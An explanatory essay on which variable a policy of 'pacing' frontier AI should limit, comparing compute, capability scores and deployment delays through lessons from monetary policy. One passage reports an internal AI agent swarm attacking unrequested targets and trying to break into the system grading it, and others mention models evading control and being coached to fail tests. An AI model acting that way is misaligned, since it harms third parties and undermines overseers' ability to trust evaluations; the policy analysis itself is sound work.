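# Which variable should a deliberate pace of AI progress control?

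## What it means to choose a pace for AI progress

In AI policy, pacing is the deliberate choice of how fast the most capable AI systems advance. The word became central to the debate on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, including those that companies have built but not released. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

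Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers the day after publication, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later counted over 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough tally in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though he adds that senior people signed at a much higher rate.

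The signers never name a quantity to limit in the text. A speed limit for cars works because everyone agrees on what a mile and an hour are, but the signers left open what to measure in place of miles. Even the phrase "automated AI development" doesn't settle it. The Institute for Progress takes the request to be about pacing automated AI research, which would point a regulator towards how companies use AI in their own laboratories. Other readers took it to be about how capable models become, which would require a quite different kind of measurement.

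Amodei went a little further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described pacing as building AI at "a balanced rate", so that companies have time to align their models (make them reliably behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators have time to confirm it. He stated explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He came closest to naming a variable in the second step, which proposes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This would limit how fast capabilities advance, though the word "unchecked" could allow progress that evaluators have examined to count differently.

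By the end of November, Amodei had become more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the passages that quantify the last two. For the speed limits, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. For pacing, he suggests capability thresholds beyond which the government could block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match. A company could comply with the waiting period while breaking the rule on capability, or the reverse.

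### Development and spread

Within about a week of the statement, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, drew up a set of proposals that includes a fairly exact definition. *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs "above a specified capability level" come into being, whether in the United States alone or across several countries. Nearly four months after the statement, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) still complained about pacing, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that "no one knows what that means".

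The pace of AI progress here concerns when a system first exists, so a model that a company finishes in March and keeps in-house until September counts from March. How fast AI spreads through society is a separate matter, which covers how many people and organisations use a model, which tasks they hand over to it, and what they permit it to do without asking. Hospitals, for example, might take years to adopt a model that its developer finished in one spring.

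AI development and the spread of AI can even change speed in opposite directions. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to devote a large minimum share of their computing to serving customers. This would leave less computing for developing new models and make existing ones more available to the public, so the frontier would slow down while the spread of AI may well speed up. Leicht would welcome something of the kind, since he argues for slower progress partly because it lets defenders keep up while the technology continues to spread. In ordinary speech, "the pace of AI" covers both development and spread, but some of the candidate variables concern the first and others the second.

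### Pause, ceiling, growth limit and gate

A regulator who has chosen which quantity to control must still decide how to limit it. If the quantity is a capability score, a pause holds the score at its present level for a fixed time. A ceiling sets a maximum score that no model may exceed. A growth limit caps how much the score may rise in each period. A conditional gate holds the score at a certain level until the developer meets a stated requirement, such as passing a safety test.

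| Rule | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Pause for one year | 100 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Ceiling at 130 | 100 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| Growth limit of 8 points a year | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 |
| Gate at 110, test passed after one year | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 |

The ceiling has no effect for eighteen months, then stops all further progress. The growth limit lets progress continue throughout, but its score after three years is the lowest in the table. The row for the pause assumes that progress resumes at its old speed. This favors the pause, since companies may store up advances in the meantime and release them all at once.

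The gate differs from the other three because its effect on timing depends on the developer. In the table, the developer reaches 110 after six months and passes the test after twelve, so the gate causes a six-month delay. If the developer had been ready to pass in month five, there would have been no delay. If nobody ever learns how to pass the test, the gate becomes a permanent ceiling at 110. A regulator using a gate fixes a condition and accepts whatever delay follows, while a regulator using one of the other three fixes a level or a schedule and has to hope that safety researchers use the time well.

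A pause is arithmetically a growth limit of zero with an end date, but people disagree about whether it counts as pacing. The AI Futures Project lists a temporary pause as the first and simplest of its options, a stopgap until better rules are ready. Leicht distinguishes pausing from pacing. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position, and by pacing he means being able to go faster or slower as circumstances require. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

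Any of these kinds of limit can apply to any quantity. A policy could set a ceiling on the computing used for a single model, a limit on the growth in its number of users, or a gate before its release. A proposal to "slow AI down" therefore leaves open both what to limit and which kind of limit to use, and much of the public argument has specified neither.

### From chips to harm

To see what the candidate quantities are, it helps to follow one model from its raw materials to its effects.

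AI progress starts with chips and researchers. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's compute in which 64% goes to making AI more capable, 19% to serving customers, and most of the rest to safeguards, other research and idle chips. Compute used to make AI more capable is called research compute, and the first candidate variable is the share of a company's total compute that it may use this way.

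Researchers use some of that research compute for experiments, training many small models to test new network designs, data mixes or learning procedures. The ideas that work raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If a new method produces the same model with half the arithmetic, efficiency has doubled, and a company under a fixed compute limit can build a model that would previously have needed twice the limit. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. For example, a training run that uses 100 units of compute, with methods twice as efficient as the base year's, counts as 200 units.

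The next link is the training run. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts. During the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Its average error at this is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Models learn in this stage, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The variable at this link is training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model.

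Once the model is finished, testers can measure what it can do. A growth limit could apply to a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results. Another general measure is pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed in November 2026 as a basis for common limits across companies. Kaplan points out that it doesn't capture anything the model learns through reinforcement learning. A capability threshold instead requires safeguards, or a halt, once testers find that a model has a particular dangerous ability.

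The company then runs the trained model, which is called inference, for customers or its own staff. Internal use usually comes first, and it turns the chain into a loop because the new model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Amodei names this process, recursive self-improvement, as the main reason AI has advanced so much faster since about the summer of 2026. The variable at this point is the number of days or months that must pass between the end of a model's training and its first use in AI research.

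Public release comes next, and a regulator can limit when it happens. Wide use comes after release, and the variable there is breadth, meaning how many people and organisations have the model, for which tasks and with what permissions. The last stage is harm, where the limit is a risk threshold, a maximum on the probability, as estimated by outside assessors, that a company's work causes some disaster. The AI Futures Project observes that this probability has to be a forecast, because counting failures afterwards is no use when a single one would be irreversible.

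Harm can also occur much earlier than this order suggests. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes a swarm of agents (models that act over many steps without supervision) attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to break into the system that graded their performance. A rule on release dates doesn't apply to a model at that stage, though a rule on training or internal use might.

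Links near the start of the chain are generally easier to measure but further from the harms people worry about. The AI Futures Project concedes that although its own proposals use quantitative, verifiable measures, such as shares of compute and delays on internal use, the pace of progress is only an imperfect proxy for risk. A limit early in the chain also restricts everything after it, including harmless uses. Even if a variable can be measured, companies may be able to game it, and limiting it may not reduce harm.

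Leicht sorts the possible rules into three types. Input limits act at the start of the chain by reducing the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further, and can be placed between almost any two links in the chain. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed in a given period. He thinks a sustainable policy would combine all three in sequence. He also insists that pacing is different from safety legislation, since a government could slow the frontier without telling companies how to make their models safe, or tell them how without slowing the frontier. That distinction holds well for input limits but less well for safety gates, because the standard a developer must meet is itself a safety requirement, and a lenient standard would slow nobody down.

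Amodei uses the term "speed limit" for his waiting period, which restricts when a company may use a model for a certain purpose but doesn't directly limit how much better the model is than the last one. A cap on how much a capability score may rise each quarter would be a more literal speed limit.

Where a limit applies can matter more than its size. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it would postpone pretraining its next model by six weeks. Lifland ran both delays through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, the six-week postponement delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, delayed the full automation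 of that research by about two weeks. The comparison favors the wait because it recurs with each new model, while the postponement happens once, and both figures come from a model of events that nobody has yet observed. Still, one mechanism would explain much of the gap. Experiments continue while pretraining is on hold, so the run begins six weeks late but with six weeks' worth of better methods, whereas the wait keeps the company's strongest model out of this research every time a new one arrives.

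## How to judge a control variable

Central banks faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted low inflation but couldn't set it directly, so they chose another quantity to hold down and hoped inflation would follow. Several of them chose badly, and the economists who argued over why developed most of the ideas needed to judge a limit on AI.

### Instrument, target and goal

A goal is what a regulator ultimately wants. An instrument is something the regulator can set. A target is a variable between the two, which the regulator watches and steers by adjusting the instrument. To bring down inflation (the goal), a central bank might buy and sell government bonds (the instrument) so that the stock of money grows at a chosen rate (the target).

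Whether a variable is an instrument or a target depends on how much control a regulator has over it. In *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Simple Stochastic Macro Model* (1970), the economist William Poole calls a variable an instrument if policymakers can set it exactly "for all practical purposes", and he admits that people may disagree about what is practical. In AI, the number of chips a company may run is close to an instrument. A capability score is a target, because a company can't set the score before it trains the model. The probability of a disaster is part of the goal. If a law caps the score, companies have to work out which instruments to use to meet the cap.

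Targets are useful partly because data on the goal arrive late. Poole observes that a central bank can see money and interest rates continuously, while figures for national income arrive after a delay. A British Treasury paper on the 1986 budget strategy, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, adds a political reason: the government hoped that publicly committing to numbers it could supposedly influence would convince markets and wage earners that inflation would fall. Both reasons apply to AI, because the worst outcomes would become visible too late to correct and rival companies need a number that each can check.

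### Where the surprises come from

Poole asked whether a central bank should fix the interest rate and let the money stock move, or fix the money stock and let the interest rate move. His model has two equations:

Y = a₀ + a₁r + u

M = b₀ + b₁Y + b₂r + v

Y is national income, r the interest rate and M the money stock. Income falls when the interest rate rises, so a₁ is negative. People want to hold more money when incomes are higher, so b₁ is positive, and less when interest rates are higher, so b₂ is negative. u is an unexpected change in spending, and v is an unexpected change in how much money people want to hold. The bank wants income to stay at its full-employment level, and its loss is the average squared gap between income and that level.

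The choice between fixing the interest rate and fixing the money stock matters only when there are surprises, because without them every interest rate corresponds to exactly one money stock. If the bank fixes the interest rate, income misses its target by u. If it fixes the money stock, income misses by (b₂u − a₁v)/(a₁b₁ + b₂). For illustration, setting a₁ and b₂ to −1 and b₁ to 1 reduces this to (u − v)/2. When the two kinds of surprise, u and v, are independent, the losses are as follows.

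| Variance of spending surprises | Variance of money-demand surprises | Loss with a fixed interest rate | Loss with a fixed money stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 4.25 |

If the central bank fixes the money stock, a spending boom raises interest rates as people compete for the same amount of money, and the higher rates weaken the boom. If it fixes the interest rate instead, it must supply whatever money the boom requires, so rates don't rise to dampen it. But when people simply decide to hold more cash, a fixed money stock needlessly raises interest rates and lowers income, whereas a bank that fixes the interest rate supplies the extra cash and income doesn't change.

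The same reasoning applies to the choice between limiting a model's training compute and limiting its capability score. If researchers unexpectedly found a method that doubled algorithmic efficiency, a compute limit would allow the whole gain, while a score limit would force the company to train a smaller model. If test questions instead leaked into the training data, scores would rise without any gain in ability, so a score limit would become tighter than intended, while a compute limit would be unaffected. Choosing between the limits requires an estimate of which kind of surprise is larger, and the answer may not last because, as Poole notes, the best instrument can change when the sizes of the surprises change.

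Poole also showed that an ideal rule linking the two variables does at least as well as fixing either alone. But such a rule requires more knowledge of the economy, and he warns that a combination chosen by intuition may do worse than both simple policies. A single measure of success is also not always enough to choose between the variables. *Optimal Choice of Monetary Policy Instruments in a Macroeconometric Model* applied his question to a detailed model of the US economy and found the two variables about equally good at steadying total output. But stock prices and some components of output swung much more when the money supply was the control variable.

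### How the money targets failed

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England from 1968, describes the British case in his memoir *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). In 1970 he and his colleagues found a fairly stable relationship between incomes, interest rates and £M3, a broad measure of money made up largely of bank deposits. The Bank used this work as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. £M3 rose sharply, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its publication.

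M1, a narrower measure of money, kept its old relationship in Britain. Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind were failing in most developed countries, and that they nearly always failed worst for the measure the country's central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly called this Goodhart's law: any regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In a later entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart called his version a throwaway line based on limited observation.

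In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government made a target for £M3 the centrepiece of its economic strategy, although the Bank had warned that the relationship wasn't reliable enough. The target soon became an embarrassment. Since the end of 1973 the authorities had intermittently used the corset, which restricted the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. According to Goodhart, it worked rather well the first time. When the authorities brought it back in 1976, banks were better prepared and moved business into channels that it didn't cover. The government then abolished exchange controls in 1979, which let banks avoid the corset by operating abroad, and removed the corset itself the following summer. Bank staff expected the returning business to raise £M3 by a little over 2% in a month, but it rose by nearly 5%.

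£M3 grew by 123% between May 1979 and March 1986, according to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, but incomes did not surge to match. Inflation fell from a peak above 20% to about 3% by October 1986. That month, the governor of the Bank of England conceded in his lecture *Financial change and broad money* that Britain had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, one of them after the government had raised the range. Ministers had already told Parliament in 1985 that forcing £M3 back into range would mean a tighter policy than other indicators justified (Hansard, 1985). Britain no longer had a £M3 target by May 1987.

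Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, describes a similar US experience in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (2006). In October 1979 the Fed began to manage bank reserves to control the growth of money. Inflation fell from double digits, but new types of bank account made the demand for M1 hard to predict. The Fed dropped the procedure in 1982 and its M1 targets in 1987.

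These events are weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than its fame suggests. Britain had no published money target until 1976, and Goodhart himself attributes much of the failure of 1972–73 to the lifting of controls, which would have changed banks' behaviour even if nobody had been watching £M3. Bernanke doubts that the law explains much of the American case, because the Fed had hardly tried to exploit the relationship before it broke. He blames deregulation and financial innovation. The British relationship may not have broken at all. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, added the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts to the equation, which then forecast £M3 well from 1981 to 1985. The corset is a clearer example of people responding to a limit. A variable used to regulate AI may therefore lose its link to harm because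 companies work around the rule, or because the technology changes as it would have without the rule.

### When a cap beats a tax

A regulator who has chosen a variable can cap it or put a price on it. Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). As in Poole's model, the choice makes no difference if the regulator knows everything, because for any cap there is a tax that produces the same result.

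Suppose a regulator wants companies to use 100 units of compute and sets a tax that it expects to achieve this. Compute turns out to be worth more to the companies than the regulator thought, so they pay the tax and use 130. If each unit does about the same amount of harm, and the tax equals that harm, the extra 30 units do no net harm, because they are worth more to the companies than the damage they cause. A cap at 100 would have given up that net benefit. But if disaster becomes likely above 110 units, the tax has failed badly, and the cap would have kept compute below the dangerous level.

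Weitzman made this exact for small uncertainties. Let the regulated good be restraint, such as cleaner air or compute left unused. The advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost of restraint, C″ is how steeply that marginal cost rises as restraint increases, and B″, a negative number, is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. With σ² and C″ both equal to 1, a nearly flat benefit curve (B″ = −0.2) gives Δ = 0.4, and the tax wins. A steep one (B″ = −3) gives Δ = −1, and the cap wins. Steeply falling benefits of restraint are the same thing as steeply rising marginal harm from the activity. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution at which a river just becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where naming a price for flights and waiting to see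 how many turn up would be foolish.

In AI, the steep cases are sudden harms, such as a model becoming able to evade its developer's control, and the flatter ones are gradual harms, such as people losing their jobs faster than they can find new ones. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* draws this conclusion and recommends caps mainly for catastrophic risks and taxes for social disruption. It adds that a tax slows progress less over time, because companies become willing to pay more for compute as it becomes more productive.

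Two further results in Weitzman bear on AI. The case for a cap over a tax is stronger when restraint is most expensive at the times it is most valuable, because a tax then produces the least restraint when society needs the most. A company close to automating its own research would probably be in that position. Having many producers with unrelated costs favors a tax, since it shifts production to whichever of them can do it most cheaply. Frontier AI has few producers, and they use similar technology, so this reason for preferring a tax is weaker there.

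However, the case for a cap when harm would be sudden is strongest if the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins. If it could begin anywhere between 100 and 1,000 units, expected harm rises fairly smoothly across that range, though the actual harm would come all at once. Weitzman's comparison uses expected harm, so not knowing the threshold makes a cap's advantage look smaller, even though crossing the threshold would be just as dangerous.

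Governments often soften caps by letting companies trade allowances, as with carbon. felipecalerof thinks this fits AI poorly, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, while a computing operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used at a startup. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* supports this concern more generally, showing that fixed limits can outperform tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, found that in a simple model either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than letting companies save allowances for later.

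### Measurability, gameability and safety relevance

Measurability is how accurately, how soon and by whom the true value of a variable can be known. How much an error matters depends on the limit. If a rule allows a score to rise by 8 points a year and the test is accurate only to within 5 points, a regulator will struggle to tell a company that complied from one that didn't. Delay matters more when the thing measured moves quickly, so a quarterly report is of little use if a model can do damage within a week. It also matters who can see the figure. If only the company can, the figure is no more reliable than the company's word, unless outsiders can inspect the records or check them against something like electricity use. Definitions also introduce error. The Bank of England lecture points out that any definition of money draws an arbitrary line through a continuous range of financial assets,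 and the line between research compute and other compute is arbitrary in the same way.

Safety relevance is how much a named harm falls when the variable falls by a given amount and companies change nothing else. It can only be assessed for a specific harm. For example, reducing the number of people who use a model may slow job losses a lot but do nothing to stop an unreleased model from attacking another company's servers. Relevance can also be negative if a limit mainly holds back the people working on defences.

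Gameability is how much of that reduction in harm companies can undo while still meeting the number. If halving a variable would by itself cut a harm by 40%, and companies' responses undo three-quarters of the benefit, the limit really cuts the harm by 10%. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that there are several distinct ways for a metric to fail under pressure. For a regulator of AI companies, it helps to separate their responses according to what would stop them:

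- Honest substitution means reaching the same end by a route that the rule doesn't limit, such as improving algorithms when compute is capped. Inspectors can't catch this, since there is nothing to catch. Only a broader or different variable helps.
- Reclassification means carrying on with the same activity under another name. British banks did this when they took business abroad to escape the corset, and felipecalerof expects AI companies to relabel research compute as inference or to split themselves into several firms. Tighter definitions help, as do rules that add up the activity of related companies.
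- Deception means reporting something false, for example by hiding a data centre or coaching a model to fail a test. This calls for inspections and penalties.

Regulators can take part in the gaming too. An authority that has announced a target wants to be seen to hit it, and may ignore it when companies manipulate the figures, as Goodhart points out in *Goodhart's law*.

### A perfect meter and a broken link

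Suppose a regulator can measure the exact number of operations in every training run immediately, and nobody can tamper with the measurement. For years, models trained with more compute have been more capable and more dangerous, so the regulator caps each run at 100 units of compute. Companies comply but shift their effort into better methods, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. After three years, the largest runs still use 100 units, but their effective compute has reached 800.

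In this example, measurability is perfect, and safety relevance was high when the cap began, because a smaller run with the same methods would have produced a weaker model. The problem is gameability, all of it through honest substitution. More inspection would not help, and some of the improvement in methods would have happened without the cap. The cap still slows capability growth, because without it companies could have combined the better methods with larger runs, but it does so by less than its designers expected and less than one would infer from the meter.

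This error would be worse than Britain's because it would give false reassurance. £M3 overshot its target while inflation fell, and that false alarm led ministers to look at other indicators. A compute meter stuck at 100 would look fine, so people would have little reason to investigate.

The regulator could cap effective compute, lowering the permitted number of operations as methods improve. This adds the missing variable, as Taylor did to repair the £M3 equation. It restores much of the link to harm, but the regulator can no longer measure the variable exactly, because someone has to estimate efficiency, probably from experiments that the companies themselves run. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the simple cap and check it against a capability test that carries no penalty, so that companies have no reason to distort the result. But if the regulator began to tighten the cap whenever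 scores rose, they would have one.

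## Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have adopted training compute more often than any other variable. A limit on it would affect when more capable systems first exist, but would leave people free to use the systems they already have. The main attraction of compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

### Counting the operations

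For a standard language model, the count is a short multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. For the many newer models that use only some of them, P should include only the parameters active for each token.

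The second method ignores the model and counts what the chips did:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the time they ran in seconds (L), their top speed in operations per second (H), and the fraction of that speed they achieved (U). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At a more realistic half speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 88,000 of these chips for twelve weeks. Newer chips are faster, so a company would need fewer of them, but a run of this size still takes a very large data centre and a conspicuous amount of electricity.

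### Checking the count from outside

A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer's model works, which Heim and Koessler consider one of the main advantages of the measure. A study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggests comparing the two counting methods. If the chip records show 10²⁶ operations but the declared parameters and tokens account for only 3 × 10²⁵, an inspector can ask what the other 7 × 10²⁵ were used for.

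Undeclared runs are harder, because the inspector has to establish that something didn't happen. For these, Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large groups of chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposing a registry that follows each chip from factory to owner, identity checks on buyers, and chips with built-in limits on how many operations they will perform. They concede that some of these mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, aren't ready to use.

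Even a perfect chip record shows only how many operations a chip performed, not what they were for. Companies use much the same hardware to train models and to run them, so a company could describe a secret training run as customer traffic. An inspector would need to see the software or the pattern of communication between chips to tell the difference.

### Thresholds already in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

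The American threshold is ten times higher. President Biden set it at 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order, and states then took up the threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA (2025) as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

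SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal in November. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

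None of these thresholds limits how fast training compute can grow. A company that crosses one takes on duties, but if it performs them, it may train a model ten or ten thousand times larger the following month. New York comes closest to requiring permission, since its legislature forbids large developers to build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so filing it would hardly delay anyone.

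Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations and two exceeded 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing power the industry would have and how companies would divide it among models of different sizes. They expected the following totals by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
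|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models each law will cover may differ from these figures. Some of the counted models will be available only in places like China, where the laws of the EU and the American states don't apply, while companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total. The medians may also be too low, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones.

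Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. That is convenient for a regulator with a small staff, but the threshold couldn't limit the pace of progress at the frontier, because it rises whenever somebody trains a larger model.

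### Proposals that would set a pace

The simplest proposal of this kind is to limit growth. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, suggested that the compute used in the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is a factor of 10^0.2 a year, or about 58% growth, which would allow compute to double every eighteen months. Nardo estimated that it was then growing by about 0.5 OOM a year, which is more than a tripling.

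Nardo modelled the target on the Paris Agreement's limit of 2°C for global warming. Nardo meant the target to unite people who disagreed about policy, so the proposal omits a justification and a means of enforcement. Its schedule starts from 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and allows 6.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 10²⁵ in 2027. Nardo chose a starting point in the past so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying negotiations.

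That choice is outdated because the schedule doesn't reach 10²⁶ operations until 2032, and two public models had already passed that figure by April 2025. Adopting it now would stop all growth at the frontier for years, rather than allow the gradual growth Nardo had in mind. A government could restart the schedule from today's largest runs, but that would reward the delay Nardo wanted to discourage.

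Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would at first ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those trained with 10²¹ to 10²⁴. An annual conference would review both figures. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would also apply to existing models above the limit. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 28 times the limit.

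In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement with a similar ceiling. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and have the authorities monitor those above 10²². Unlike a plain compute cap, it would also restrict research into better training methods.

Training would be far more visible at some of these figures than at others. The chip numbers below are based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100, again assuming the chips run at half speed.

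| Operations | A100 chips needed for twelve weeks | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 88,000 | California and New York thresholds |
| 10²⁵ | 8,800 | EU threshold |
| 10²⁴ | 880 | Ceilings in both draft agreements |
| 10²² | 9 | Start of monitoring in MIRI's draft |
| 10²¹ | 1 | Start of regulation in Miotti and Wasil's draft |

The largest training runs in the table take place in a small number of enormous buildings, while the equipment for the smallest would fit in a cupboard. Training compute is therefore easy to observe for the largest runs, but a treaty with a low ceiling would depend on tracking nearly every advanced chip.

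### What a capped run can buy

Effective compute, which also counts improvements in methods, keeps growing under a cap on operations.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year, a gain of 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their OOMs add. Under Nardo's target, effective compute would therefore grow by 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 OOM a year, a factor of about 4.75. If a government froze training runs at 10²⁶ operations, the largest run allowed after one year would be equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations using the methods in place when the cap began. After two years, it would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁶.

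Both rules would still slow progress a lot, though neither would hold it close to the intended rate. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has historically grown about fourfold a year. With efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year without any rule, or 144-fold over two years. Over the same two years, it would grow 23-fold under the growth limit and 9-fold under the frozen cap.

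All of this depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. In a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. The range matters more than the central estimate, as the table shows.

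| Time for efficiency to double | Efficiency gain per year | Value of a 10²⁶ cap after two years | Growth in effective compute under the 0.2 OOM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8× | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.9× a year |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.0× a year |
| 7.6 months (tripling each year) | 3.0× | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.8× a year |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 8.4× a year |

These estimates come from a time when people did nearly all AI research. Amodei describes AI progress speeding up since models began helping to build their successors. He was describing progress in general and gave no figure for efficiency, but if efficiency gains have sped up too, the bottom row may be closer to the present than the middle rows.

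A cap could also change how quickly training methods become more efficient. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have more reason to look for efficient methods, and would have spare researchers and chips to do it with. But a cap would also make it harder to discover methods whose benefits only become apparent in very large runs. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### Lowering the cap as methods improve

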